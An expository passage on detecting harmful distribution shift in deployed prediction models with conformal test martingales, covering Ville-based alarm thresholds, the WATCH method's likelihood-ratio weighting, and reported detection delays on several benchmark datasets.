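*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) explains that an alarm threshold of 100 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. In practice, the threshold can be somewhat lower. For a 5% false-alarm rate, Ville's inequality gives a threshold of 20, but *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calculates that about 18.7 is enough for one such test with no time limit, and 11.2 for monitoring that ends after 200 cases.

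An ordinary martingale can also raise an alarm when a change is harmless, for instance when easy days become more common. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes the p-values with likelihood-ratio weights, as in weighted conformal prediction, so the bets are against the hypothesis that the weights fully account for the change. An alarm then means that the probabilities of outcomes in a given situation have changed, or that the mix of situations has changed too much for the estimated weights to correct. A second martingale, based only on the situations, helps to distinguish these two cases.

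On medical spending data with a harmless shift, the ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms and the weighted one did not. With the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, the weighted martingale detected a harmful change in how outcomes depend on inputs after an average of 116 cases on medical spending, 190 on bicycle rentals and 173 on superconductors, over 200 runs. A test that tracked the miss rate directly took 537, 603 and 803 cases. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as weighted ones, so the weights help by avoiding unnecessary alarms, not by speeding up detection.

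A utility with one case a day takes almost four months to collect 116 cases. The false-alarm bound doesn't limit this delay, and the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the data are exchangeable.

Early versions of *WATCH* also omitted the condition that each new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues have since added it, and their experiments satisfy it. An agent that raises the pumps only after a day with a small error violates this condition, so the false-alarm bound wouldn't cover it.
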